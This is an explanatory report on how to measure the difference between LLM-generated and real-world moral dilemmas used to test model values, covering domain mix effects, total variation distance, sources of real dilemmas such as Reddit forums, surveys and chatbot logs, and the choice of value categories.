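# Measuring the gap between AI-generated and real dilemmas with a shared classification scheme

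## What is compared, and why the mix of dilemmas matters

In a dilemma, someone must choose between actions that are each supported by a value or an obligation. For example, a nurse who has seen a colleague steal painkillers from the ward can report it out of honesty or keep quiet out of loyalty. To find out how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rank conflicting values, researchers give them hundreds or thousands of dilemmas and record which action each model picks.

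Asking a model directly what it values gives a different answer from making it choose between values. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* that a priority is an ordering, so it shows only when two values compete. They gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and then a series of concrete conflicts. Benevolence and tradition ranked higher in the conflicts than in the questionnaire for all ten models, and conformity ranked lower for nine.

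People post real dilemmas to advice forums every day, but a researcher who needs a thousand of them in a uniform format can get them faster by having a language model write them. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that tests of model values often rely on such generated dilemmas, and warn that these may miss the trade-offs people actually face. Researchers can check this by labeling a generated set (dilemmas written by a language model) and a real set (dilemmas people reported or asked about of their own accord) with the same categories, then measuring how far the results differ.

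### From choices to a value profile

To turn choices into a value profile, researchers attach one or more values to each action and then count. The count can be as simple as the times a model chose a value minus the times it passed that value over, which is how Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DailyDilemmas*, computed it. Chen and colleagues used a ratio. They sorted the values behind 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums into four broad groups, and for each pair of groups *i* and *j* they computed a winning rate:

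$$R_{ij} = \frac{\text{dilemmas in which the model prefers } i \text{ to } j}{\text{dilemmas in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ compete}}$$

A group's overall score is the mean of its three pairwise rates. A score of 0.5 means the group wins as often as it loses.

Both calculations summarize a whole set of dilemmas, so the result depends on which dilemmas are in the set. The table uses an invented example to show how large this problem can be. It breaks down a set of real dilemmas and a set of generated ones by domain, meaning the area of life in which the dilemma arises. The last column shows how often an invented model sides with loyalty when loyalty conflicts with honesty.

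| Domain | Real set | Generated set | Model chooses loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Romance | 25% | 10% | 70% |
| Friends | 15% | 15% | 60% |
| Work | 12% | 40% | 30% |
| Strangers | 8% | 15% | 20% |

Suppose the conflicts between honesty and loyalty are spread over the domains in these proportions. Weighting the last column by the real set's percentages gives 64% for loyalty, while weighting it by the generated set's gives 47%. A researcher using the real set would report that the model leans clearly towards loyalty, and one using the generated set would report that it leans slightly towards honesty, although within each domain the model chose loyalty at the same rate in both sets.

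Actual models do vary from one domain to the next, though not necessarily by this much. In the results of Chen and colleagues, security scored higher and growth lower in the women's advice forum than in the careers forum for all three models tested. The women's forum supplied 3,095 of the posts and the careers forum 1,760. If those numbers had been reversed, the pooled profile would probably have moved towards growth. Dividing by the number of dilemmas in which two values compete corrects for how often each pair comes up, but not for which domains it comes up in.

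A ranking that holds in every domain will normally hold when the mix of dilemmas changes. For example, all three models preferred growth to personal connection in each of the four forums, and the difference was statistically significant in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The mix matters when a model's behaviour changes from one category to another, which a researcher cannot tell from the pooled average alone.

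Relationships can have the same effect as domains. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), six models read about someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The closer the culprit was to the witness, the less often the models chose reporting the crime as their answer. This tendency was strong when the models were asked whether people report such crimes and weak when they were asked whether reporting is right. Their answers about what they would do themselves were closer to their answers about what is right. A set with many family dilemmas can therefore make a model seem less attached to fairness, but the size of the effect depends on the question.

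Direct measurements of the effect of the mix alone come from ordinary tests with right answers, not from moral dilemmas. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew sets of 1,000 questions from one large pool, using four recipes for the mix (one purely random, the others based on subject), and scored 15 models on each set. Depending on the recipe, a model's accuracy moved by an average of 3.4 percentage points in English and about 5 in Korean. These shifts are modest, but in a value profile a few points are enough to decide which of two closely matched values ranks first.

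The mix can affect scores far more when real requests are unevenly distributed. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) studies a system that answers questions by looking up documents. Its real users asked repeatedly about the same few pages, while the machine-written questions were spread across the whole collection. A program that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the machine-written ones.

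### The steps of the comparison

The comparison itself has five steps.

1. Collect the two sets. The real set might consist of forum posts or requests to a chatbot.
2. Fix a classification scheme, a list of categories with definitions. For dilemmas the scheme can hold three such lists: the values at stake, the domain, and the relationship between the people.
3. Label every dilemma in both sets, applying the same definitions in the same way. The nurse's dilemma gets "honesty against loyalty", "work" and "colleague".
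4. Compare shares. A share is the fraction of a set that carries a given label.
5. Look for missing cells. A cell is one combination of categories, such as honesty against loyalty, at work, with a manager. It is missing when the real set has examples of it and the generated set has none.

The second step has to come before the third because someone who draws up categories while reading the generated set will have no category for whatever that set lacks.

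Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, carried out the first four steps in a different field, requests to AI coding assistants. They compared 718 opening messages from programmers to an assistant with 1,229 problem statements from two widely used tests. A language model applied their scheme to both collections, recording which kinds of information each request contained (the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps that reproduce a fault, and so on). Requests with little more than a statement of the problem made up 88% of the real messages and 7% of the test problems. That gap is obvious without a summary statistic, but most gaps are smaller and spread over many categories, so a single number helps.

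### Total variation distance

The number that is easiest to interpret is the total variation distance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets' shares:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

$p_i$ is the share of category *i* in the real set, and $q_i$ is its share in the generated set. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have no category in common. In the invented example, the differences are 20 points for family, 15 for romance, 0 for friends, 28 for work and 7 for strangers. They add up to 70 points, and the distance is half of that, or 0.35.

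The formula halves the sum because every misplaced dilemma counts twice, once in the category that has too many and once in the category that has too few. The result means that 35 of every 100 generated dilemmas would have to change domain for the shares to match. Work would lose 28 and strangers 7, while family would gain 20 and romance 15. The distance is also the largest difference in share between the two sets for any group of categories. Work and strangers together make up 55% of the generated set and 20% of the real one, which gives the same 35 points. Researchers also use other measures, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but few translate so directly into numbers of dilemmas.

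The distance also limits how much the mix can distort an average. If a model behaves the same way within each domain in both sets, the two averages can differ by at most the distance multiplied by the spread between the model's highest and lowest domain percentages. The invented model ranges from 80% for family to 20% for strangers, a spread of 60 points, so the maximum difference is 0.35 × 60 = 21 points. The actual difference was just under 17. For a model whose choices hardly change from domain to domain, the maximum would be small even on a badly skewed set.

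### One list at a time, or all three together

The distance of 0.35 compares domains only. A researcher can also compute separate distances for values and relationships, and all three can be zero even when the sets are very different.

Two sets of dilemmas can match on each list separately and still differ in how the categories combine. In another invented example, the real and generated sets each contain 100 dilemmas. In both sets, half the dilemmas are about family and half about work, and half involve a conflict between honesty and loyalty and half between fairness and care, so the sets match perfectly on either list. But in the real set, 40 of the 50 honesty dilemmas concern family and 40 of the 50 fairness dilemmas concern work. In the generated set, 40 of the 50 honesty dilemmas concern work and 40 of the 50 fairness dilemmas concern family. The sets therefore differ by 30 percentage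 points on each of the four combinations. Half of the 120-point total is 60, so the distance over combinations is 0.60. Two sets that match on every combination always match on each list as well.

Comparing combinations is therefore the stricter test, but it needs a lot of data. Ten value conflicts, five domains and eight relationships make 400 cells, so a set of 1,000 dilemmas averages two or three per cell and leaves many cells empty. Designers of generated sets avoid this problem by filling a small grid evenly. Zhang and colleagues crossed 12 pairs of opposed values with three domains (public, professional and personal) and wrote one template for each of the 36 cells. Each domain therefore gets exactly a third of the templates, which is sensible for an experiment but doesn't show how often people face each kind of conflict.

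Missing cells need a separate search because they barely change the distance. A cell that holds 1% of the real set and none of the generated set adds only 0.005 to the total. But the missing dilemmas matter a lot to anyone who wants to know how the model handles that situation, and reweighting (counting some generated dilemmas more than others) cannot fix the problem because the cell has no generated dilemmas to count.

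### What the labels leave out

Even under the strict test, a large distance between two accurately labelled sets of dilemmas shows that they differ, but a distance of zero shows only that they match on what the scheme records. They can still differ in length, detail, stakes or ambiguity. If they do, the ceiling on distortion no longer holds, because it depends on a model treating dilemmas with the same label in the same way.

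The clearest difference the labels miss is in stakes. The nurse who saw a colleague take painkillers and a clerk who saw a colleague leave ten minutes early both get the labels "honesty against loyalty", "work" and "colleague". Models treat such cases differently. In the *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* experiment, the assaults ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that broke bones, and the models' rate of reporting rose with the harm.

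The detail in a dilemma can change a model's judgment even when the facts stay fixed. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) rewrote 302 dilemmas in up to three ways, without changing the two available actions, and gave them to 22 models. One rewrite spelled out the good that breaking a moral rule would do, and another described the victims' suffering vividly. Most of the resulting shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule. These two rewrites don't have to change a dilemma's labels for value, domain or relationship, so a generated set written in a flat, sparse style could match a real set on all three and still lead a model to follow the rule more often. The third rewrite replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. It had the smallest average effect, and it is the only one of the three that would show up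 in the relationship labels.

How a dilemma is told also affects models' verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Retelling a post from another point of view, without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3% of verdicts. Trivial edits changed 7.5%, about as many as would change between runs anyway. The models were assigning blame rather than choosing between actions, so the figures may not carry over exactly. Verdicts were least stable on morally ambiguous posts, especially those where the models blamed nobody, so a generated set of mostly clear-cut dilemmas would make a model look more consistent than it is.

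Two collections can have similar proportions of each label and still differ in form. *GEMCo* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) compared 124 real email counselling conversations with 86 that counsellors and role-players had written as a stand-in. The same two classifiers, one for what counsellors do in their messages and one for the emotions clients express, assigned labels in similar proportions to both collections. But the real clients wrote 345 words per message on average, against 214 and 139 in the two parts of the stand-in. Nearly a quarter of the real conversations stopped after one or two messages, while all the stand-in conversations ran to their end.

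Researchers who suspect that their scheme misses a feature can add a category for it. Kim and colleagues did this for the amount of information in a request, then tested whether it mattered by rewriting 381 of the test problems to resemble real messages. On average, the seven models they tried solved 6.4 percentage points fewer of the problems after the rewrite. The two collections also differed sharply in how casual or formal their wording was, but changing that alone made little difference. Adding categories is only a partial remedy, because researchers cannot know in advance which unrecorded features will change a model's choices, and no scheme can include them all.

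A researcher can also compare the two sets without categories, by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and checking whether the sets occupy different regions. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) took this approach, and its classifier separated machine-written web-search questions from verified ones with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Question length alone gave 0.79. But as *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes, embeddings measure how much two collections differ without describing how. A researcher using them would not learn, for example, that the generated set has no dilemmas about lying to a manager to protect a colleague.

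## Which real dilemmas serve as the standard

Researchers can take real dilemmas from several sources: forums where people ask for a verdict on their own conduct, forums where they ask for advice, surveys, and chatbot logs. Different people write in each of these, and for different reasons, so the gap between generated and real dilemmas depends partly on which source the researchers choose.

| Source | Who writes | What prompts the writing | What drops out |
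|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict forum | Forum members, who tend to be young | Doubt about something the writer did | Obvious wrongs, deleted posts, posts that drew few comments |
| Advice forum | People who sought out a forum on one subject | A decision the writer still has to make | Subjects whose forums the researcher left out |
| Survey | A sample that researchers recruited | A researcher's question | Whatever participants forget or keep to themselves |
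| Chatbot requests | Users of one product | A wish for help, usually with a task | Conflicts that the user never spells out |

Survey answers only loosely fit the definition of a real set, since participants describe a dilemma at a researcher's request. But researchers can choose who takes part in a survey, which nobody can do on a forum.

### A catalogue of dilemmas from a verdict forum

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", a member describes something they did, and others judge whether they were in the wrong and explain why. For *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (2025), Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues downloaded 509,230 of these posts. After dropping posts with fewer than five comments and cleaning the rest, they kept 369,161, written between April 2018 and July 2021.

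Three of the researchers developed the categories from forum posts. They read about 400, drafted a list of dilemma types, and revised it on another 100. The list has 29 types under six themes: fairness, feelings, harm, honesty, relational obligation and social norms. Each type names something a person may be doing wrong. In a relational omission, for example, someone fails to do what another person in the relationship expects of them, and in a relational transgression they do something the other person disapproves of. When 79 students used the list to classify forum posts, they chose "other" only 0.04% of the time.

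Next, 1,227 online participants labelled 5,090 posts, with at least three readers for nearly every post. Readers assigned an average of 2.76 types per post, and at least two readers agreed on at least one type for 88.2% of posts. The researchers then trained several language models to predict, from the text alone, how prominent each type was in a post. The best model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.51 with the readers' combined ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.58 for a single human reader. The model was therefore almost as good as one reader, though one reader is a fairly unreliable guide to how others will label a post.

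Yudkin and colleagues used this model to label the other 364,071 posts. Relational transgression was the most common type, at 44.2% of posts. Other common types included behavioural overreaction (35.7%), relational omission (24.0%), unintended harm (22.9%) and rudeness (21.2%). Thirteen of the 29 types appeared in more than 10% of posts.

These shares add up to well over 100% because a post can have several types, so the formula for total variation distance doesn't apply to them directly. A researcher who wants a single distance has to assign each post one main type, or else compare the types one by one.

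The study also compared dilemma types across relationships. The researchers asked 100 people for words that describe their relationships, then searched the posts for those words after "my", as in "my sister". They found 41 relationships in 298,632 posts, which, combined with the 29 dilemma types, gave 1,189 combinations. Posts that mentioned a boyfriend were more typically about cheating or whether the writer was expecting too much, while relational omissions and reporting someone to an authority were more typical of posts that mentioned a mother. In closer relationships, the relational types were more prominent, and questions about procedure or reporting people were less so.

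For anyone designing a generated set, the table is a good guide to which types go with which relationships, but it is less suited to finding missing cells. Each entry is an average of the model's scores, not a count of posts, and a post about a quarrel with a manager goes in the "mother" row if the writer mentions "my mother". To find missing cells, a researcher would have to count the posts directly.

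### What the forum and the researchers leave out

The forum's members are not a representative sample of the public. Yudkin and colleagues cite a figure that 44% of Reddit users are aged 18 to 29. The dilemmas are also selective, because people rarely ask strangers for a verdict when they already know they behaved terribly. The most serious harms are therefore probably missing. On average, only 31% of the weighted verdicts on a post were negative. A generated set with more serious wrongdoing could look unrealistic compared with the forum's posts even if people do face such situations.

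Researchers then filter the posts again to suit their own purposes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took posts from the first three months of 2025 and dropped any that were under 1,000 characters, deleted or removed. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) started with 3,272 posts from the same months and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) went much further because they worried that models would recognize the forum from their training data. They had a model retell 22,451 posts without the forum's jargon, then asked it three times whether each retelling came from the forum. They kept the 1,618 (7.2%) that the model never recognized.

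Each of these filters makes sense for the study that used it, but they produce different standards. The 1,000 most disputed posts would make an ordinary generated set look too clear-cut. The 1,618 unrecognized posts probably lack many of the forum's most typical quarrels, since those are the easiest to recognize. A researcher who reuses an existing set of real dilemmas should find out what its makers removed and, where possible, use the unfiltered posts instead.

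People who post on advice forums usually haven't made their decision yet, which suits a test where a model has to choose between actions. But each forum covers one subject, and Chen and colleagues found that careers and friendship forums differ in which values most often conflict. They took their posts from an existing collection of five forums and left out the general one to keep the contexts distinct. Careers posts make up 31% of their set because of how many the collection happened to hold, so that figure isn't evidence of how often people face career dilemmas. Domain shares from pooled advice forums are therefore a poor standard for a generated set, although the mix of values or relationships within a single forum can still be a useful one.

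### The same catalogue applied to a survey

Because forum users might be unusual, Yudkin and colleagues ran a second study with 550 people matched to the US census on basic characteristics. They asked each person to describe an experience that had made them worry about being "in the wrong". They excluded 40 people whose answers were very short or came from ChatGPT, which had produced identical stories about a birthday party. Another 144 participants labelled the remaining 510 descriptions using the same 29 types.

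The frequencies of the types in the two sources correlated at *r* = 0.73; the researchers had predicted at least 0.4. Relational transgression, relational omission and relational demand (expecting something of the other person) were among the four most common types in both sources. But the most common type in the survey was unintended harm, not relational transgression.

Some rarer types differed a lot in frequency between the two sources. Privacy violations appeared in 2.3% of forum posts and in more than 10% of survey answers. Perhaps people worry about privacy more often than they post about it, or the survey's phrase "in the wrong" brings different memories to mind than the forum's blunter question.

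The labelling may also explain part of the difference. People labelled all of the survey answers, while a model labelled nearly all of the forum posts. When students labelled forum posts in the pilot study, the rarest type appeared in 3.3% of posts, compared with 1.2% when the model did the labelling, so the model may have missed some uncommon types. The 5,090 posts that people labelled can't settle the matter as they stand, because the researchers chose equal numbers of condemned, cleared and disputed posts. The cleanest check would be to have the same readers label the survey answers and a random sample of forum posts together.

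### Why a correlation is not a distance

A correlation of 0.73 is good evidence that the types common on the forum tend to be common elsewhere. It doesn't measure how closely the shares match, which matters more for a value profile. Correlation depends on whether the types that are above average in one source are also above average in the other, and it would stay the same if every type's difference from the average in one source were doubled.

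In an invented example, four types make up 55%, 25%, 15% and 5% of one source, and 31%, 25%, 23% and 21% of another. Each share in the second source is 20 points plus a fifth of the corresponding share in the first, so the correlation is exactly 1. Yet the shares differ by 24, 0, 8 and 16 points, which gives a total variation distance of 0.24.

The correlation can also be low when two sources are almost interchangeable. If the shares are 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% in one source and 24%, 25%, 25% and 26% in the other, the correlation is −1, although the distance is only 0.02.

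A language model could easily write dilemmas that keep some of the real ranking of types but are spread much too evenly across them, for example if a developer asks for equal coverage of every type. A high correlation with the forum would hide this excess evenness. Yudkin and colleagues report correlations because they were asking a different question, whether their findings generalize. They have published their data, so a researcher who assigns each dilemma one main type could compute the distance between their two sources.

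### How few dilemmas a chatbot log contains

If the aim is to learn how a model will treat its users' dilemmas, the obvious standard is what people ask chatbots. The best-known public source is WildChat, a dataset of conversations that users agreed to share in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. Most of these conversations don't involve dilemmas.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, estimated how many requests for personal advice involve a tension between values. They sampled 10,000 opening requests in English and had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, pick out those that sought personal advice. The model then rated how relevant each of 19 values was to each of these requests. The values came from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which sorts them into four broad groups. A request counted as a value tension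 if at least two values from different groups were central to it.

Of the 10,000 requests, 92 sought advice, and 23 of those (25%, 95% confidence interval 17.3% to 34.7%) contained a value tension. Poole and Jahanbakhsh call the estimate conservative because conflicts can also surface later in a conversation or in requests for help with a task. But it may overcount dilemmas in the sense used here, because two values can both be central to a request without supporting opposite actions.

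Twenty-three cases are far too few for a comparison by category. With five domains, the average is between four and five cases per domain. If five of the 23 cases concerned work, the estimated share would be 22%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 42%. Generated sets with 15% and 40% work dilemmas would both be compatible with that estimate. In the earlier example with 400 cells, at least 377 would be empty, and a researcher could not tell which of the missing kinds of dilemma are rare in real life and which are merely absent from the sample.

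The remedy is to label far more requests. Value tensions made up 0.23% of the sample, so collecting 1,000 of them would mean labeling about 435,000 opening requests, or anywhere from 290,000 to 650,000 given the uncertainty in that rate. WildChat is large enough for this, but the work would require an accurate first filter that takes little compute.

Companies that run chatbots have much more material. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Removing repeat users left about 639,000, and in 37,657 of these, users asked for personal guidance. That is about 6%, more than six times the share of advice requests in the WildChat sample. The two figures are hard to compare because Anthropic looked at conversations instead of opening requests, used its own definition of guidance, and studied a different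 product in a different year.

If a quarter of Anthropic's guidance conversations contained a value tension, there would be over 9,000 such conversations, enough for a detailed comparison. Nobody has published the actual number. Anthropic released the share of conversations in each domain but not the conversations themselves, so outside researchers can't classify them with their own scheme.

Even the published shares differ greatly from the forum's. Health made up 27% of the guidance conversations with Claude, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. When Yudkin and colleagues grouped forum posts by topic, the largest clusters were family, at 21%, and the office, at 8.4%. The two sets of topics don't match closely enough to calculate a distance between them. Still, a generated set with a quarter of its dilemmas about work would overrepresent work relative to the forum but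 roughly match the conversations with Claude.

The standard also depends on who the users are. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health was the leading personal topic in all four countries, but religious questions were prominent in Pakistan and self-reflection in Brazil. A set of real dilemmas collected mainly from American users would miss such differences, and so would a generated set built to match it.

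### Using one real source to judge the distance from another

Real sources differ from one another, so the distance between a generated set and one of them is hard to interpret alone. A natural comparison is the distance between two real sources under the same scheme. If, for example, the generated set and the survey were both 0.30 from the forum, replacing the forum with the generated set would shift the mix of dilemmas no more than replacing it with the survey. If the survey were only 0.08 from the forum, the generated set would differ from the forum much more than another real source does.

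Nobody appears to have done this for dilemmas, but figures for general chatbot use show how large the reference set can be. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, labelled 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia by what the user wanted and compared the results with OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT worldwide.

| What the user wanted | WildChat, Australia | ChatGPT worldwide |
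|---|---|---|
| Have a task done | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Get information or advice | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Express something | 11.3% | 18.1% |

The differences are 35.0, 28.2 and 6.8 points, so the total variation distance is 0.35. Two collections of real conversations can differ this much even when both involve the same company's models and the scheme has only three categories. As Ma and colleagues point out, the collections also differ in period, in how users came to be included and possibly in how the labels were applied, so the distance doesn't measure how Australians differ from everyone else.

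A distance between real sources also limits what any generated set can achieve. For a forum *F*, a survey *S* and a generated set *G*, the total variation distance always satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}(F,S) \le \mathrm{TV}(G,F) + \mathrm{TV}(G,S)$$

If the two sources of real dilemmas are 0.35 apart, the generated set must be at least 0.175 from one of them. Because it can't match both, a developer does better to specify which population the test is for than to try to match "real dilemmas" in general.

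The yardstick is easy to abuse by choosing two real sources that differ widely. Ma and colleagues also measured the share of WildChat conversations that were work-related in several countries, and found 40.9% for the United Kingdom and 83.8% for China. With only two categories, the distance is the difference between the shares, or 0.43. Almost any generated set would look acceptable against a yardstick that large. The researcher should choose the two real sources before measuring anything, and both should be populations that the test is meant to cover. The same labeller should handle all three sets, and the sets should be large enough to distinguish the distances from sampling noise.

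Checking the categories one at a time also helps. If family dilemmas make up 40% of one real source, 30% of the other and 20% of the generated set, the generated set has too few by either standard. This finding is stronger than any overall distance because it doesn't depend on which real source the researcher chooses. If the generated share were 35%, it would fall between the two real shares, and there would be no reason to change it.

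### When people wrote the dilemmas

A single source can also change so much over time that its early and late parts are effectively different populations. In the Australian WildChat data, self-expression (which includes personal reflection and relationships but also small talk and role play) mostly stayed below 10% of conversations through 2023 and 2024. It reached 34% in January 2025 and 60% in June. This rise alone puts the June 2025 topic mix at least 0.50 away from that of a typical month a year or two earlier, which is more than the distance between Australia and the world in the table above.

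Ma and colleagues suggest that people may have used the chatbot for more kinds of requests as they became familiar with it, and that improved models may have contributed. The mix of people using WildChat's free service may also have changed. The size of the shift matters more for the comparison than its cause, because a generated set that matched the requests of 2023 could be badly out of date by 2025.

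Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, found drift in WildChat without using categories. They compared groups of English requests using an embedding-based similarity score, where 1 means two groups are indistinguishable. Randomly chosen groups scored 0.96 on average, while groups from different periods scored 0.54, and the score fell as the periods grew further apart. Groups from different places scored 0.05. The random groups serve as a control, and their high score shows that very little of the difference was due to chance. But the score reflects wording and format as well as subject, so it can't show that people's dilemmas changed this much.

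A researcher can guard against drift by taking the real set from a short, recent period and measuring the distance between the older and newer halves of that set. Recent forum posts and their verdicts are also less likely to be in the training data of the models being tested, which is partly why van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from early 2025.

The disadvantage of recent posts is that a language model may have written them. The forum posts Yudkin and colleagues used all predate ChatGPT, but those in newer collections may not. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, searched 51 Reddit communities for machine-written text from 2022 to 2024 and found little overall, but up to 9% in some communities in some months. To be cautious, they counted only long texts that the detector was almost certain were machine-written, so the true figures may be higher.

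*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) is more reassuring, at least for communities where people ask for information, because the questions there still seem to be human-written. At these levels, machine-written posts would barely change the shares. If language models wrote 5% of a real set, those posts could change its distance from a generated set by at most 0.05. The proportion of machine-written posts could be higher in 2026, so a researcher who collects new posts should run a detector on them before using them as the standard.

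## Choosing the categories

Researchers can take each of the scheme's three lists (values, domains and relationships) from an existing theory or derive it from a collection of texts. Either way, the categories limit which differences the comparison can find, because two sets of dilemmas that differ only within categories will look identical.

Each list should describe one aspect of a dilemma. The five domains in the running example break this rule because "family" and "friends" describe people as much as areas of life, so a dilemma about hiring a cousin could count as family or work. With separate lists, the labeller can choose "work" for the domain and "relative" for the relationship. The relationship list also needs a label for dilemmas without a clear relationship. Yudkin and colleagues could identify one of their 41 relationships in only about 80% of forum posts.

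### Lists from theory

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which hundreds of studies have used, has ten values in four groups.

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (concern for all people and nature), benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) | Self-enhancement |
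| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle so that neighbouring values have compatible motives and values on opposite sides conflict. Because the circle is continuous, like a colour wheel, Schwartz called the borders between values "arbitrary". *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the same circle into 19 narrower values, which researchers can merge back into ten, four or two groups.

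The narrower values can matter. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who valued a safe and stable society tended to expect harm from immigration, while valuing personal safety made no difference. A single "security" category would have hidden this difference. But fine distinctions can be hard to measure. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) report in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* that researchers using a short questionnaire could separate only seven of the original ten values and had to merge some neighbouring ones.

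Moral Foundations Theory, the other common source of categories, traces moral judgments to a handful of basic concerns. Their number and definitions vary between versions, so saying only that a scheme uses "the moral foundations" doesn't specify its categories. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) uses six: care, proportionality (people should get what they deserve), equality, loyalty, authority and purity. Russo and colleagues also used six, but they had a single fairness foundation in place of proportionality and equality, and they added liberty.

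A theory-led list is independent of both sets of dilemmas, and other researchers can apply it to their own material. But it can lack categories for everyday conflicts. Neither Schwartz's ten values nor either version of the foundations includes honesty, so the nurse's dilemma has no obvious label. Keeping quiet fits benevolence. Reporting the theft could count as conformity because it follows the rules, as security because it protects patients, or as universalism, so two careful labellers could easily disagree. The omission matters because cheating and deliberate dishonesty drew the most negative verdicts of the 29 dilemma types that Yudkin and colleagues studied.

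Yudkin and colleagues also checked how closely their types track the foundations, using a dictionary of words associated with each foundation. The three fairness types had correlations of 0.20 to 0.29 with the fairness foundation. Deliberate dishonesty, privacy violations and divulged secrets had correlations below 0.1 with every foundation. The dictionary may partly explain these low correlations, since even the fairness types, which should match the fairness foundation almost by definition, reached only 0.29. Still, the result is a good reason not to use the foundations as the only list of values.

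### Lists from data

Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, derived a list of topics from 102,998 posts on the verdict forum. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how strongly each post belongs to each group. About 40 groups scored best on a statistical test, but some of these held more than 15% of the posts and had uninformative keywords, so they used 70.

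Three of the researchers then proposed a name for each cluster after looking at its keywords and some of its posts. They agreed exactly on 17 clusters, chose similar words for 41, settled 9 by discussion and failed to agree on 3. Merging clusters with the same name left 47 topics, plus an "other" group with 6.5% of the posts.

The topics include family, friends, work, money, communication and manners. They mix relationships with domains, and some, such as manners, are neither. A researcher would have to sort them before using them in a scheme with three lists.

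Russo and colleagues instead built a list of values for the Moral Dilemma Dataset, their collection of retold forum posts. A classifier found 3,783 different value expressions in the reasons that people and language models gave for their verdicts. Many were near-duplicates, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". A clustering program grouped the expressions into 73 clusters, and a language model named each one. Five people then revised the clusters, and four of them arrived at the same final list of 60 values.

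Anyone who reuses the published list should check it first, because it has only 59 entries and omits some values that appear in the results. Honesty is missing, although it is among the ten values that both people and models mentioned most, and so are protection, prosperity and self-care. The list also comes from the values that onlookers cite when they judge someone, which may differ from the values that conflicted in that person's dilemma. It is therefore more useful for naming categories than for estimating how common each one is.

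### A hierarchy built from advice forums

Chen and colleagues built their list of categories from the dilemmas themselves, in four steps. Each of their 5,728 posts came with a description of the dilemma as two options with drawbacks and benefits.

1. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option in one to four words, which produced 2,288 different values.
2. A program turned each value into an embedding and grouped the values whose embeddings were close together.
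3. GPT-4o gave each group a name that covered the values in it.
4. The researchers repeated the grouping and naming on the new, broader values until four remained.

The finished hierarchy groups 2,288 values into 175 categories, then 33, then 4. For example, "perseverance in love" belongs to "loyalty in relationship", which belongs to "commitment", which belongs to "benevolence and connection". The other three top-level groups are "security and stability", "achievement and impact" and "exploration and growth".

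Chen and colleagues chose four levels and four top groups in advance, for clarity and coverage, so the four groups aren't evidence that there are four basic values. They set the sizes of the levels in between with a formula that shrinks the list by the same factor each time. Going from 2,288 values to 4 in three steps gives levels of about 276, 33 and 4. They also merged groups with identical or very similar names, which probably explains why the second level has 175 values instead of 276.

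Two of the researchers checked the first step on 400 posts, or 800 options. Both accepted the model's value for 92% of the options. The test was fairly lenient, since they saw the model's answer and justification before judging. Labellers who had to name the value themselves would probably have agreed with the model less often.

To check the grouping, two researchers each assigned 458 of the bottom-level values to one of the four top groups. They agreed on 423, and the hierarchy matched their choice on 96.7% of those. This shows that the program sorted values into the four groups much as people would. The check can't establish that four groups are enough, because the researchers had to choose one of the four even when none fitted well, though Chen and colleagues also take it as evidence for that.

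The hierarchy did show clear differences between forums. With the 33 mid-level values, the most frequent conflicts in the men's, women's and friendship forums were between security and respect, connection or commitment. In the careers forum, the most frequent was between stability and growth, followed by security and self-actualization. A larger share of the possible pairs of values came into conflict in the women's forum than in the others. This difference remained when the researchers resampled the posts to check whether the forum's larger size explained it.

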